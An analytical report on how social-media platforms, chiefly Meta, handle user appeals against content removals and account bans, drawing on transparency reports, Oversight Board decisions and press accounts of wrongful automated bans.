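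This is only weak evidence against YouTube's appeals process. The 9.6 percent includes advertisers, and YouTube's precision for ads was 96 percent. YouTube also says that people check most flagged videos first, which should remove some errors before anyone needs to appeal. A fair comparison would need the precision of the final decisions and the reversal rate for the same group of videos.

Outside bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 59 percent for cases where the content could be reviewed. But few users take a dispute that far, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

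### What platforms would need to disclose

The most important missing fact is whether a person or software decided each appeal. In the common template, platforms report figures by content category, EU country and calendar month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The template also has a table that divides moderation actions between software and human review. It has no such division for appeals, even though the DSA restricts automation in appeals and permits it in moderation actions.

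Adding a column would help only if its terms were clear. X labelled nearly all the moderation decisions it submitted to the Commission's database as involving no automation and dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked no database records as fully automated. If companies labelled appeals just as loosely, "human review" could include approving software's recommendations in batches.

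A stricter definition would count an appeal as human-reviewed only if a person opened the case and was free to reverse the decision. Platforms could then publish the number of appeals, the reversal rate and the handling time separately for appeals decided by a person, those where a person approved a software recommendation, and those decided by software alone.

Even with those figures, a higher reversal rate among human reviewers would not prove that they were better, because triage may send them the hardest cases and leave the obvious spam to software. A company could avoid this problem by having experienced reviewers judge a random sample of the appeals that software had rejected, without telling them the result. The software would be doing well by human standards if they granted 2 percent of these appeals, but 30 percent would mean that many users had lost good appeals.

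The same test works for human decisions and would distinguish platform A from platform B. It also has to include successful appeals, or nobody would notice platform C's leniency.

Appeals cannot reveal mistakes that nobody contests. Finding them requires a random sample of all moderation decisions, including those against suspected fake accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced something similar, a worldwide measure called enforcement precision that is meant to track mistakes without relying on appeals. A platform would also need to report how many of its terminated accounts it believes are fake and how it knows.

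Platforms could deal with the carry-over between reports by tracking decisions over time. Meta already does this for its automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later undoes. For the first half of 2025, it counted how many of that period's automated actions it had overturned by the end of July. Platforms could report appeals the same way, by taking the decisions made in a given month and recording how many users appealed, how many won and why. The reason matters because companies now report a reversal whether they corrected their own mistake, accepted new evidence from the user or applied a rule that had since changed.

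## Meta: appeals against removed posts

The best evidence on who decides appeals over Facebook and Instagram posts comes from the Oversight Board, which can question Meta about how it handled a particular case. Its decisions describe one appeal that software rejected and another that software closed, without a person reviewing either one.

### From the appeal to the Oversight Board

Facebook users in the EU can appeal when Meta removes a post, restricts it under local law, or demotes it (shows it to fewer people). Users can explain themselves in some appeals, and Meta has promised the European Commission better options for EU users.

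According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, people can appeal unless there are "extreme safety concerns". In 2022 Meta accepted no appeals over child exploitation imagery. But in the first half of 2025, Facebook received 55,618 EU appeals over "child sexual exploitation, abuse, and nudity" and restored 25,689 items. That category is broader than exploitation imagery and might include a parent's photo of a baby in the bath, so Meta may still refuse appeals over the worst material.

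Software helps decide which cases reach a person. Meta ranks content for human review by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. These criteria make sense for finding harmful posts but work badly for finding wrongly removed ones. A removed post isn't spreading, and a high score for likely violation may be the mistake the user is appealing against. Meta does not explain how far it adjusts the ranking for appeals. It said in 2024 that its technology prioritises human review of appeals "where necessary", which implies that some appeals get no human review.

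A user who loses the internal appeal may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board. Meta must obey the board's ruling on the post and consider whether it can treat identical posts the same way. The board can also recommend changes to the appeals system, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

Meta reviews a case again once the board selects it. In the wampum belt case and both cases below, Meta reversed its decision at that point, before the board ruled. These reversals show that Meta could recognise its mistakes once its staff looked properly. But the board often picks cases because something seems to have gone wrong, so these three can't be used to estimate how often internal appeals fail.

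### An appeal rejected on a classifier's score

In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless on the ground, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video as violent and graphic content.

Software rejected the user's appeal because Meta's classifiers gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, published that December, states that Meta made both decisions "automatically based on a classifier score, without any human review". The board did not establish whether software scored the video again for the appeal or reused the first score.

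After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Meta had lowered the score threshold at which it automatically removed graphic content from Israel and Gaza. This caught more violations but also made wrongful removals more likely. Meta had not restored the old threshold by 11 December. The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistaken removal of the video. But if the classifiers really were highly confident, Meta might have removed it under the old threshold too.

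When a platform lowers its threshold for removing posts, more of the removals will be wrong, which is a good reason to assign more people to appeals. In this case, a classifier score decided the appeal as well as the removal.

When Meta reviewed the video again, it could not tell whether internal organs were visible, which the rule prohibited. It also concluded that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness of the violence. The board agreed about the warning screen and objected only to Meta's practice of excluding such posts from recommendations to adults.

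According to the board, Meta's software seemed unable to apply a warning screen on the basis of a caption condemning the violence, and it was unclear whether the classifiers could send such a post to a reviewer. If the software could not apply the screen, repeating the same check would not have produced the right result.

A human reviewer might also have got it wrong. In an earlier case about a video from Sudan, the board had found that Meta told reviewers to apply its prohibitions exactly as written. The rule on visible organs did not let them use a warning screen. A reviewer who looked closely might have seen that no organs were clearly visible and restored the video, but one who thought some were visible would have had to reject the appeal. Human review would have been reliable only if the reviewer could also apply the exception for raising awareness.

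The Oversight Board again asked Meta to publish, for each rule, the number of automated removals and the share it reverses after human review. Meta's EU reports now give the number of automated removals and successful appeals for each rule, but not the share of removals that human reviewers reversed.

### An appeal closed to save reviewers' time

The other case began with a September 2020 Instagram post that showed the cartoon character Squidward next to false claims about the Holocaust, including that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. Five weeks later, Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial.

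The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) reports that users flagged the post six times. Software handled four of the reports, either classifying the post as harmless or closing the report without human review. People reviewed the other two, one just before the ban and one in May 2023, and left the post up both times. Meta accepts that the second reviewer was wrong but, as in the wampum belt case, has no record of the reviewer's reasons.

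The person who had reported the post in May 2023 appealed, but Meta's software closed the appeal. As a result, no one at Meta could correct the original mistake, which a human had made, until the user went to the Oversight Board.

Meta told the board that it had closed the appeal under its "COVID-19 automation policies". It introduced these in 2020, when it sent reviewers home and had fewer people to check posts. The policies closed cases that met certain criteria, which Meta did not specify, and kept open those that might be high risk. The post may have ranked low because fewer than about 500 people had seen it, but this is a guess.

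The Oversight Board also heard from the person who posted the meme, who claimed to be a comedian parodying the far right. The board found no sign of parody in the post. It noted that the user had insisted to critics in the comments that the claims were "real history", evidence that a reviewer who looked only at the image would have missed.

By the time Meta closed the appeal, the World Health Organization and the United States had declared the COVID-19 emergency over. The board worried that an emergency measure had become permanent. It asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all its pandemic automation, and said it would consider the request met once Meta listed each policy and when it ended.

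In a March 2024 reply included in Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* (2024), Meta said it no longer used automation to make up for a pandemic shortage of reviewers. But it had reconfigured the automated system instead of switching it off, and kept the COVID-19 label because changing it would have been technically difficult. Users whose appeals went through the system were now told that this was a standard decision made by Meta's technology.

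The pandemic justification had therefore ended by March 2024, but Meta was still using software to decide some appeals. Meta said it was implementing the recommendation in full, although its reply did not list the policies or give any dates.

Meta also admitted that its earlier answers to the board could have been clearer, which leaves some doubt about why it closed the Holocaust appeal. The board believed a leftover emergency policy was responsible, but the reconfigured system, still running under its old name, could also have closed it. That would be more worrying, because Meta would then have closed the appeal under its normal policy.

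Meta's later reports on the board do little to settle this. Turner's summary for the second half of 2025 does not mention automatic closure. In the longer appendix, Meta marks as complete some recommendations that it has only partly carried out. For example, the board asked for figures on restricted accounts, profiles and pages by region and country, and Meta considers this complete because it publishes such figures for the EU.

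### Which removals Facebook reverses

In Facebook's EU report for January to June 2025, Meta counted 2,253,559 appeals against the removal of ordinary content, which includes posts, photos and comments but not advertising or Marketplace listings. It restored 786,034 items, or 35 percent. The success rate varied widely between rules, as the table shows for the rules with the most appeals and for cybersecurity.

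| Rule | Removals made by automation | Appeals | Restored, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 41,393 | 94% |
| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 78% | 100,417 | 58% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 140,904 | 54% |
| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 215,271 | 39% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Intellectual property | 60% | 111,270 | 21% |
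| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| All removals | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

Appeals tended to fail under rules where people had made most of the removals. Facebook restored at most 17 percent of appealed items under the rules on bullying, violence and hateful conduct, but more than half under the two rules on sexual content, which software mostly enforces. Spam is the main exception to this pattern.

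One explanation is that software makes more mistakes, or at least mistakes that are easier to spot. It can confuse a classical sculpture with a naked person, an error almost anyone would see. Deciding whether a joke about an ethnic group is hateful takes more judgement, and a second reviewer applying the same rule will often agree with the first.

The 55 percent for nudity also makes it unlikely that Facebook usually just repeats the original check. Repeating it would mostly give the same answer, as apparently happened with the Al-Shifa video. Many of these appeals must get a different check, which could be a person looking at the photo or a slower, more accurate classifier.

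The 12 percent for hateful conduct may partly reflect mistakes that reviewers share, as in the wampum belt case. Meta doesn't break down its hateful conduct figures any further, so we can't tell from them which parts of the rule cause problems. Meta told the Oversight Board in 2024 that it puts the same label on all harmful stereotypes, including Holocaust denial, because this improves its classifiers' performance.

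The 94 percent for cybersecurity is so high that case-by-case review seems an unlikely explanation. Meta's matching software recognises web addresses as well as images and text. Perhaps Meta had wrongly listed a harmless address as malicious, then corrected the entry and restored all the posts that linked to it. If so, the appeals may have succeeded without anyone reading them individually, and restoring the posts in bulk would be reasonable.

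Users also appealed nearly 427,000 demotions. Over 207,000 of these followed fact-checks, and Meta lifted only 4 percent of them. Software had imposed almost all of the rest, and Meta lifted 56 percent of those. Many of these demotions affected posts that had not broken a rule, because Meta also demotes content it considers problematic or low quality.

About 10 percent of appeals by people who had reported ordinary content succeeded, compared with 43 percent of the 6,296 appeals by people who had complained on legal grounds such as defamation, privacy or intellectual property. The legal complainants may have had stronger cases. Meta also reviews their complaints differently, with people checking the original notices and considering the information the complainant supplies.

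Maynard gives a combined rate for Facebook and Instagram in the next six months, but it covers many kinds of appeals, so it cannot show whether appeals against removed posts became more or less successful.

### What the 0.9-hour median covers

Meta's median of 0.9 hours covers more than appeals over removed posts. It combines Facebook and Instagram, and for authors it includes appeals over terminated accounts, advertising and lost services. Facebook's report lists about 7.8 million appeals from authors and account owners, some of which also cover Instagram. Only 29 percent of the 7.8 million were against the removal of ordinary posts. If all the others took a few minutes, the median would stay below an hour even if every appeal over a removed post took a week.

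The median for reporters, also 0.9 hours, is somewhat more informative because about 70 percent of reporter appeals on Facebook concerned ordinary content. Unless the share on Instagram is very different, Meta must have answered a fair number of ordinary-content appeals within an hour.

It is also unclear whether Meta counts appeals that software closes without a review. Including them would lower the median waiting time, perhaps a great deal. A company could then halve its published figure by closing more appeals automatically.

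To make the figure useful, Meta could publish separate medians for posts and accounts, and report how long the slowest tenth of cases take. A median alone doesn't show long delays, such as when a post about an election is restored three weeks after the vote.

### The automation overturn rate

The automation overturn rate is the share of automated actions that Meta later reverses. It was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. The rate includes reversals made without an appeal, because Meta sometimes finds its own mistakes. Meta considers it only a rough indicator of accuracy, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

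For content on Facebook alone, Meta gives the rate by language:

| Language | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Dutch | 20.3% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

All 24 languages that Meta lists have rates above the overall rate of 4.1 percent, because the two measures cover different things. The overall rate probably also includes accounts. Facebook automatically terminated 105 million accounts in the EU, presumably many of them fake, and restored very few, which would lower the overall rate. The 4.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often software wrongly removes posts.

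The language figures are hard to reconcile with the number of items Meta restored after appeals. Software removed 19.3 million pieces of ordinary Facebook content. Even at Slovenian's rate, Meta would have restored 1.14 million of them, but it restored only 786,034 items after appeals. Either Meta restored at least 350,000 posts without a successful appeal, or the language table leaves out many removals. Spam that contains only a link, for example, may not be counted under any language.

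Meta's figures include a mistake only if Meta reverses it, so they don't necessarily mean that its software works four times better in Slovenian than in Italian. The Slovenian rate could also be low because fewer Slovenian speakers appeal, or because Meta has fewer people who can check their posts. The Maltese rate may be based on a small number of posts, but that can hardly explain the rates for Italian and Spanish.

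Meta could settle the matter by having fluent speakers check the same number of randomly chosen automated removals in each language. If they found errors in 20 percent of the Slovenian sample, the low overturn rate would mean that most mistaken removals of Slovenian posts went uncorrected.

### Changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. Meta did not say how this affected appeals.

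If Meta's changes led to fewer unfair removals, one would expect fewer appeals. The success rate would fall if Meta stopped removing borderline posts, because the remaining appeals would be weaker, but it might rise if Meta spent the time it saved on more careful reviews. Facebook's EU figures start in the same month as the changes, so they don't include an earlier period for comparison.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide enforcement precision at about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of June 2026. If Facebook's EU removals in early 2025 had been equally precise, about 2.1 million of the 23.8 million would have been wrong. Successful appeals restored 786,034 items, so at least 1.3 million wrongly removed items would have stayed down unless Meta found the mistakes itself. The estimate is rough because the precision figure is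 worldwide and a year newer, but it suggests that appeals reverse well under half of wrongful removals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) makes the problem sound much smaller by repeating an earlier finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million mistakes, though the true number may be far lower. Because the percentage is a share of all content, it also doesn't show how likely a removed post is to have been removed by mistake.

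In the same March 2026 update, Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. It also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. After such a bug, Meta could restore all the affected posts at once, including those of users who never appealed, which would be faster than having people review each appeal.

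By mid-2026 Meta was also using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find nudity on Facebook that its other systems had missed. This could lead to more appeals, since software already makes 94 percent of Facebook's nudity removals in the EU and more than half of the appeals against them succeed. But a language model may be better at telling a breastfeeding photo from pornography, which could make both removals and appeals more accurate.

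Meta has been less clear about AI's part in appeals, although it reportedly promised that people would keep the final say. Its moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900, according to Drecksler (2026), an e-commerce newsletter writer who links the cut to Meta's plan to shift the work to AI. If the number of appeals stays the same and people decide them all, the remaining moderators will have less time for each one, unless Meta moves some of them from first decisions to appeals.

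## Meta: appeals against disabled accounts

Since spring 2025, thousands of people have complained that Meta mistakenly disabled their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often while accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Many believe that software rejected their appeals. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Most of the public evidence on that claim comes from the users.

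### The bans of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Meta told administrators of Facebook Groups, which are forums run by users, that it had removed their groups for breaking its rules. One group, where more than 680,000 members shared memes about bugs, had supposedly broken the rule on dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta admitted a "technical error", according to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*, and later told Social Media Today that it had fixed the problem.

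Users were reporting similar problems with their own accounts. Meta denied that there was a wider issue and said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in incorrect enforcement. The second claim could be true even if Meta was wrongly disabling many accounts, as long as it had done so at about the same rate before.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people had contacted the broadcaster about bans by August. Meta had not told the people in the article which post had led to their bans, so they had to guess. A 21-year-old in Texas wondered if the cause was a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, a Massachusetts restaurant owner suspected a video of her staff that she had shared with the words "love these kids". Meta confirmed neither explanation, though both are plausible.

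The bans continued through 2026, and some did not involve accusations about children. In September, Meta restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures, according to *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026). A month later it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, as *Metas Willkür unterworfen* reports. Meta denies that it enforces its rules according to people's politics.

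### Three bans, step by step

In May 2025, Meta banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, from Instagram under its child exploitation rule. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. The BBC then asked Meta's press office about the case, and within hours Meta banned Ryan from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook. He got Facebook back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its article.

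If the BBC is right about the moderator, a person upheld a ban that Meta later called a mistake. The second ban suggests that Meta restored the account without removing whatever triggered the first one, though the company has not explained either decision.

Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old sports photographer in Kansas, got most of his work through Instagram, where he had nearly 20,000 followers. In July 2026, Meta disabled his account under its rule on the "sexualization of children". He appealed, saying the account had nothing to do with children, but Meta rejected the appeal and made the ban permanent. When he looked for help, one AI system directed him to another. He then went to a local television station, which reached a human at Meta. The company admitted its error and restored the account but did not answer questions about the cause, according to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has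 Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026).

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her accounts on 24 September 2026, including a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. Meta said the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but did not name a rule. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She could reach only chatbots, which could not help. Her story comes from *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post based on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News.

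Other users waited much longer. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal, appealed in March 2026 when Meta accused her of fraud and deception. Meta rejected the appeal after a week, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report. A Calgary DJ told CTV News that Meta had promised him an answer in one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130 days.

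Eric Cunningham, a Chicago teacher whose appeal failed within minutes, concluded that the decision was "clearly not done by a person" (CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). He may be right, but a reviewer with a short queue could reject an appeal that quickly after glancing at the flagged image. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) mentions users whose appeals failed within moments, which is harder to explain if a person looked at the account. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't show whether a person was involved either.

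### When a journalist calls

Meta often reversed a ban soon after a reporter asked about it. The Texas user got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. A Maryland teenager who posted pictures of her dogs got hers back, with an apology, only after a local station got involved (CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*).

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until The New York Times intervened.

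These cases can't show how often appeals fail, because journalists pick sympathetic people and a restored account makes a better story than a ban that Meta upholds. Facebook also restores many accounts after ordinary appeals, without a journalist's involvement.

These reversals show that Meta can reopen a case after telling the user that no further review is possible. Unless the reporters supplied new evidence, Meta already had what it needed to recognise the mistake, and the person or system that handled the earlier appeals either did not consider that evidence or judged it differently.

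### What a user can do, and what a user loses

According to the BBC, Meta suspends an account and promises to look at it again if the user appeals. Meta restores the account if the appeal succeeds and makes the ban permanent if it fails. The six months that EU law allows for complaints do not help someone whose one appeal has already failed.

In its final notice to a Maryland high-school student, Meta said that nobody could see her account, that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review. Deletion makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because restoring an account later helps the user much less if its photos and messages are gone. It could also destroy evidence that the user needs to contest the ban before an outside body.

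Users can have trouble identifying their case. Levi Beers, who lost a long-standing Facebook account in January 2026, told the Oversight Board in a public comment that Meta had given him no reference number for the decision. He argued that without one, neither an outside body nor Meta's support staff could reliably trace what had happened.

Identity documents help with only some kinds of ban. They can show that an account belongs to a real person or help its owner recover it from a hacker, but they can't show that the owner did not post an illegal image. In Rodney's case, Meta needed to establish both who owned the accounts and who had been using them when the material appeared.

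A ban can also spread to a user's other accounts. The Maryland student and her mother lost linked Facebook and Instagram accounts. Disabling linked accounts makes sense for a real abuser, who could otherwise carry on under another name, but it also means that a person banned by mistake can lose both their business page and their family photos.

Some users tried paying to reach a person. Meta sells a subscription, Meta Verified, that includes round-the-clock support from an agent by email or chat. Cunningham and another banned user, George Dixon, both signed up and told CBS News that they still got no help. Other users told the Oversight Board that they had opened new accounts just to buy the subscription, and some lost those too, because Meta prohibits people from opening an account after a ban.

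It is unclear whether Meta Verified agents can reverse a ban or only pass on a complaint. If they can reverse one, paying users have a better chance of getting a wrongful ban overturned than other users. Otherwise, Meta is selling support that is of little use to banned users, who need it most.

### Why Meta acts quickly on child safety

Meta has good reason to disable accounts quickly when it suspects child exploitation, because an abuser who keeps an account for another week may contact more children. It may therefore disable an account after a single severe violation. According to the guide that CBS News quotes, Meta removes exploitative content whatever the context or motive. But it may let the person keep their account if they do not seem to have acted maliciously, for example because they were trying to raise awareness of abuse.

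The company also faces heavy legal pressure. At a trial in early 2026, New Mexico's attorney general accused it of failing to deal properly with child exploitation. In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children.

Meta told the BBC that it looks for adults whom teenagers have reported, or who repeatedly search for harmful terms, and that it may remove their accounts. Some accounts therefore come under suspicion because of what people do rather than what they post, which may explain why some users can't find an offending post.

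Meta also has some reason to keep details secret, because they could teach offenders how to avoid detection. One Maryland student said Meta cited privacy and security when it refused to tell her what she had done (WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*). But Meta could often name the post without revealing how its software found it. If the post contained an illegal image, Meta could describe the image instead of sending it back.

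Speed matters more in suspending an account than in deciding the appeal. Users can't contact children through a disabled account, so a reviewer can take an extra day to examine the evidence. The delay is hard on an innocent user, but much less so than a wrongly rejected appeal.

### How many bans were mistakes

Nobody outside Meta can work out from the published complaints how many accounts it has disabled by mistake. An online petition about wrongful account bans had nearly 22,000 signatures in June 2025 and more than 65,000 a year later. But anyone can sign it, including people who never lost an account and people whose bans were justified, and many wrongly banned users will never have heard of it.

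Counts of official complaints have similar limits. Maryland's attorney general closed 425 complaints about Facebook and Instagram between the start of 2025 and March 2026, but some concerned other problems. Massachusetts received more than 300 complaints about Meta in 2025, and Boston 25 News does not say how many involved bans.

Repro Uncensored's figures are more detailed, though press reports have confused them. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives 657 account takedowns on Meta in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the 657 incidents were on all platforms, and 514 of them were on Meta's. The group had counted 210 on Meta in all of 2025. The increase might reflect more bans, or more people knowing where to report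 them. The group could document an answer in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it is unknown whether a person gave any of those answers.

Even a low error rate would be enough to produce all these complaints. If Meta had been wrong about 1 percent of the 635,000 accounts it announced in July 2025, it would have falsely accused the holders of 6,350 accounts, and at 10 percent, the holders of 63,500. The complaints are consistent with either rate. To narrow the range, Meta would need to publish how many accounts it disables under the child exploitation rule, how many of their owners appeal and how many get their accounts back, and then have experienced staff check a random sample of the accounts that stayed disabled.

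Some evidence of false alarms comes from people other than the banned users. An abuse investigator testified in New Mexico that Meta's use of AI was flooding investigators with false reports of child sexual abuse. That makes mistaken bans more believable, but the testimony was about reports to investigators, not bans, so it can't be used to calculate how often bans are mistaken.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

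The Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account on 4 June 2026. Meta had referred the case itself, so the board was not hearing a user's appeal and received no statement from the account holder.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a "whore". Meta also sent the board two posts about other people, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a photo of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport.

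The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the matter to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed the insult and gave the account a strike. The second time, it found the bullseye posts and permanently disabled the account, along with others linked to the same user. The board says that internal experts took part, but it does not say how many people reviewed the account.

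The account was close to the strike limit for a permanent ban, but the threats led Meta to apply its separate rule for single grave violations, which the board calls "one and done".

The board agreed with the ban. It considered the bullseyes credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouragement to others to do so. The posts had no public interest value that could justify keeping them, and earlier penalties had not changed the user's behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live. The board thought temporarily suspending a user's ability to post would be more likely to work.

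It was also troubled that the journalist had needed friends at Meta to get the threats reviewed. The banned users had similarly needed a reporter. In both cases, the normal channels had failed, but someone with connections could get Meta's staff to look properly at an account.

The board found Meta's rules scattered and sometimes contradictory. Users may lose the ability to post for 30 days at five strikes according to one page and at ten according to another. Meta does not publish all the penalties it uses on Instagram. The board wants Meta to tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, what role automation played and how they can appeal, and to keep this information available to them after they lose the account.

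The decision contains little information about how Meta decides appeals. More than 750 people sent comments that met the board's terms, and many complained about instant rejections or the lack of human oversight, but the board calls the accounts of instant rejections anecdotal. It also reports complaints about Meta Verified without making a finding. According to the board, when someone reports an account, Meta checks the profile picture, the name, past strikes and a limited number of recent posts. If appeal reviewers see no more than that, they could easily miss an old photo or a pattern of searches that led to the ban.

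Because the case was a pilot, the board made no formal recommendations. Instead it set out principles for all social media companies, including several on appeals. Users should be able to give written reasons and still see the company's justification and any exceptions that might apply. Companies should explore letting users tag an appeal with an exception, such as news reporting or satire. The board said an appeal is ineffective if it puts "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. AI can help make reviews more accurate, but companies should take account of what users write and give priority to human review in "edge cases", especially where one violation can cost someone their account.

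If software identifies the edge cases by looking for low confidence scores, it will miss wrong decisions that it scored with high confidence, such as the one on the Al-Shifa video. It would be safer to have a person review every appeal against a permanent ban for a single violation, at least when the user gives a specific reason. The board's principles don't include this rule. Its list of figures that companies should publish also leaves out how many users appeal and how many succeed.

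Meta welcomed the decision and said it would respond after reviewing it, according to the technology blog AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had 60 days to reply, but that deadline applies to formal recommendations, so Meta may not have had to reply.

Users still can't appeal a disabled account to the board. Board member Michael McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the pilot did not give the board a general mandate for such cases. Turner, writing for Meta, had presented the pilot as progress on "account appealability", which overstates it, since no user could have brought the case.

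### AI support assistants

Meta announced a central support hub for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. The company claimed in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its relative success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent in the United States and Canada that year, with help from AI. In March 2026, it began offering an AI support assistant worldwide for problems such as changing a password or profile settings (Meta, 2026). McConnell adds that the assistant can help users understand why Meta removed their content, what appeals are open to them and what happens next.

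These functions are different from deciding an appeal, and an assistant that can reset passwords may have no power to reconsider a ban. Ault's experience with the chatbots shows that she had no way to ask a person about her appeal after it was rejected, but it doesn't prove that software rejected it. When The Canadian Press asked Meta about her case, the company pointed to a support post that included news of the assistant.

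Giving the assistant more power would be risky. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including an old one from Barack Obama's White House. A chatbot that could lift bans on its own would be an obvious target for people Meta had banned for good reason. The assistant could instead collect the user's explanation and pass it, with the case history, to someone with the authority to decide.

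### Who makes the final decision

According to Infobae, Meta's March 2026 promise to leave the final say to people applies specifically to appeals over disabled accounts. The plain reading is that a person decides every such appeal, but the promise could cover only those left after software has closed the rest, as software has done with some appeals over posts.

Meta closed Ault's case within minutes, six months after making the promise, which is hard to reconcile with the first reading. The New York Times also reported in July that AI was handling both bans and appeals. But "handling" could mean anything from sorting the queue to rejecting the appeal, and neither report includes Meta's record of an individual appeal.

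Meta's staff have reason to doubt that human reviewers can keep up with appeals. Employees told The Guardian in November that Meta had cut some moderation teams by half or more, and that reaching someone who could reverse a decision had become much harder, even for users who knew an employee. The Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for manual review, according to *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, a Vietnamese news report by Báo Hà Tĩnh. Neither figure is specific to account appeals, so Meta may have kept the reviewers who handle them while cutting others.

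Meta's main defence is that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. The figures come from Meta's own tests, and the press reports do not include its definition of a mistake or the languages it tested. A spokesman also said that older AI tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times raised with the company. The new tools may therefore not be to blame for those bans, but that does not explain why people like Hanson lost their appeals.

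Lawsuits have not yet settled the question. The reported testimony in New Mexico was about how Meta detects abuse, not how it handles appeals. PetaPixel reports that a growing number of users have turned to US small claims courts, and that some seem to have recovered their accounts as a result. If Meta restores an account before it has to produce records, the case is unlikely to reveal who rejected the appeal.

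## Matching banks that keep removing content after successful appeals

A successful appeal may restore a post without fixing what caused its removal. In early 2022, Facebook was automatically removing copies of a political cartoon that was in one of Meta's matching banks by mistake. Meta granted 210 of the 215 appeals against these removals but left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

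### How matching works

A bank entry starts when a reviewer decides that a picture or video breaks a rule and that the platform should catch further copies. Software then computes a fingerprint, or hash (a string of data derived from the picture or video), and stores it in a bank for that rule.

When someone uploads a picture, the software computes its fingerprint and compares it with the entries in the bank. Resizing a picture changes its fingerprint only slightly, whereas it would completely change an ordinary file checksum. The distance between two fingerprints can be the number of positions at which they differ, and the platform treats two pictures as the same if that distance is below a set threshold.

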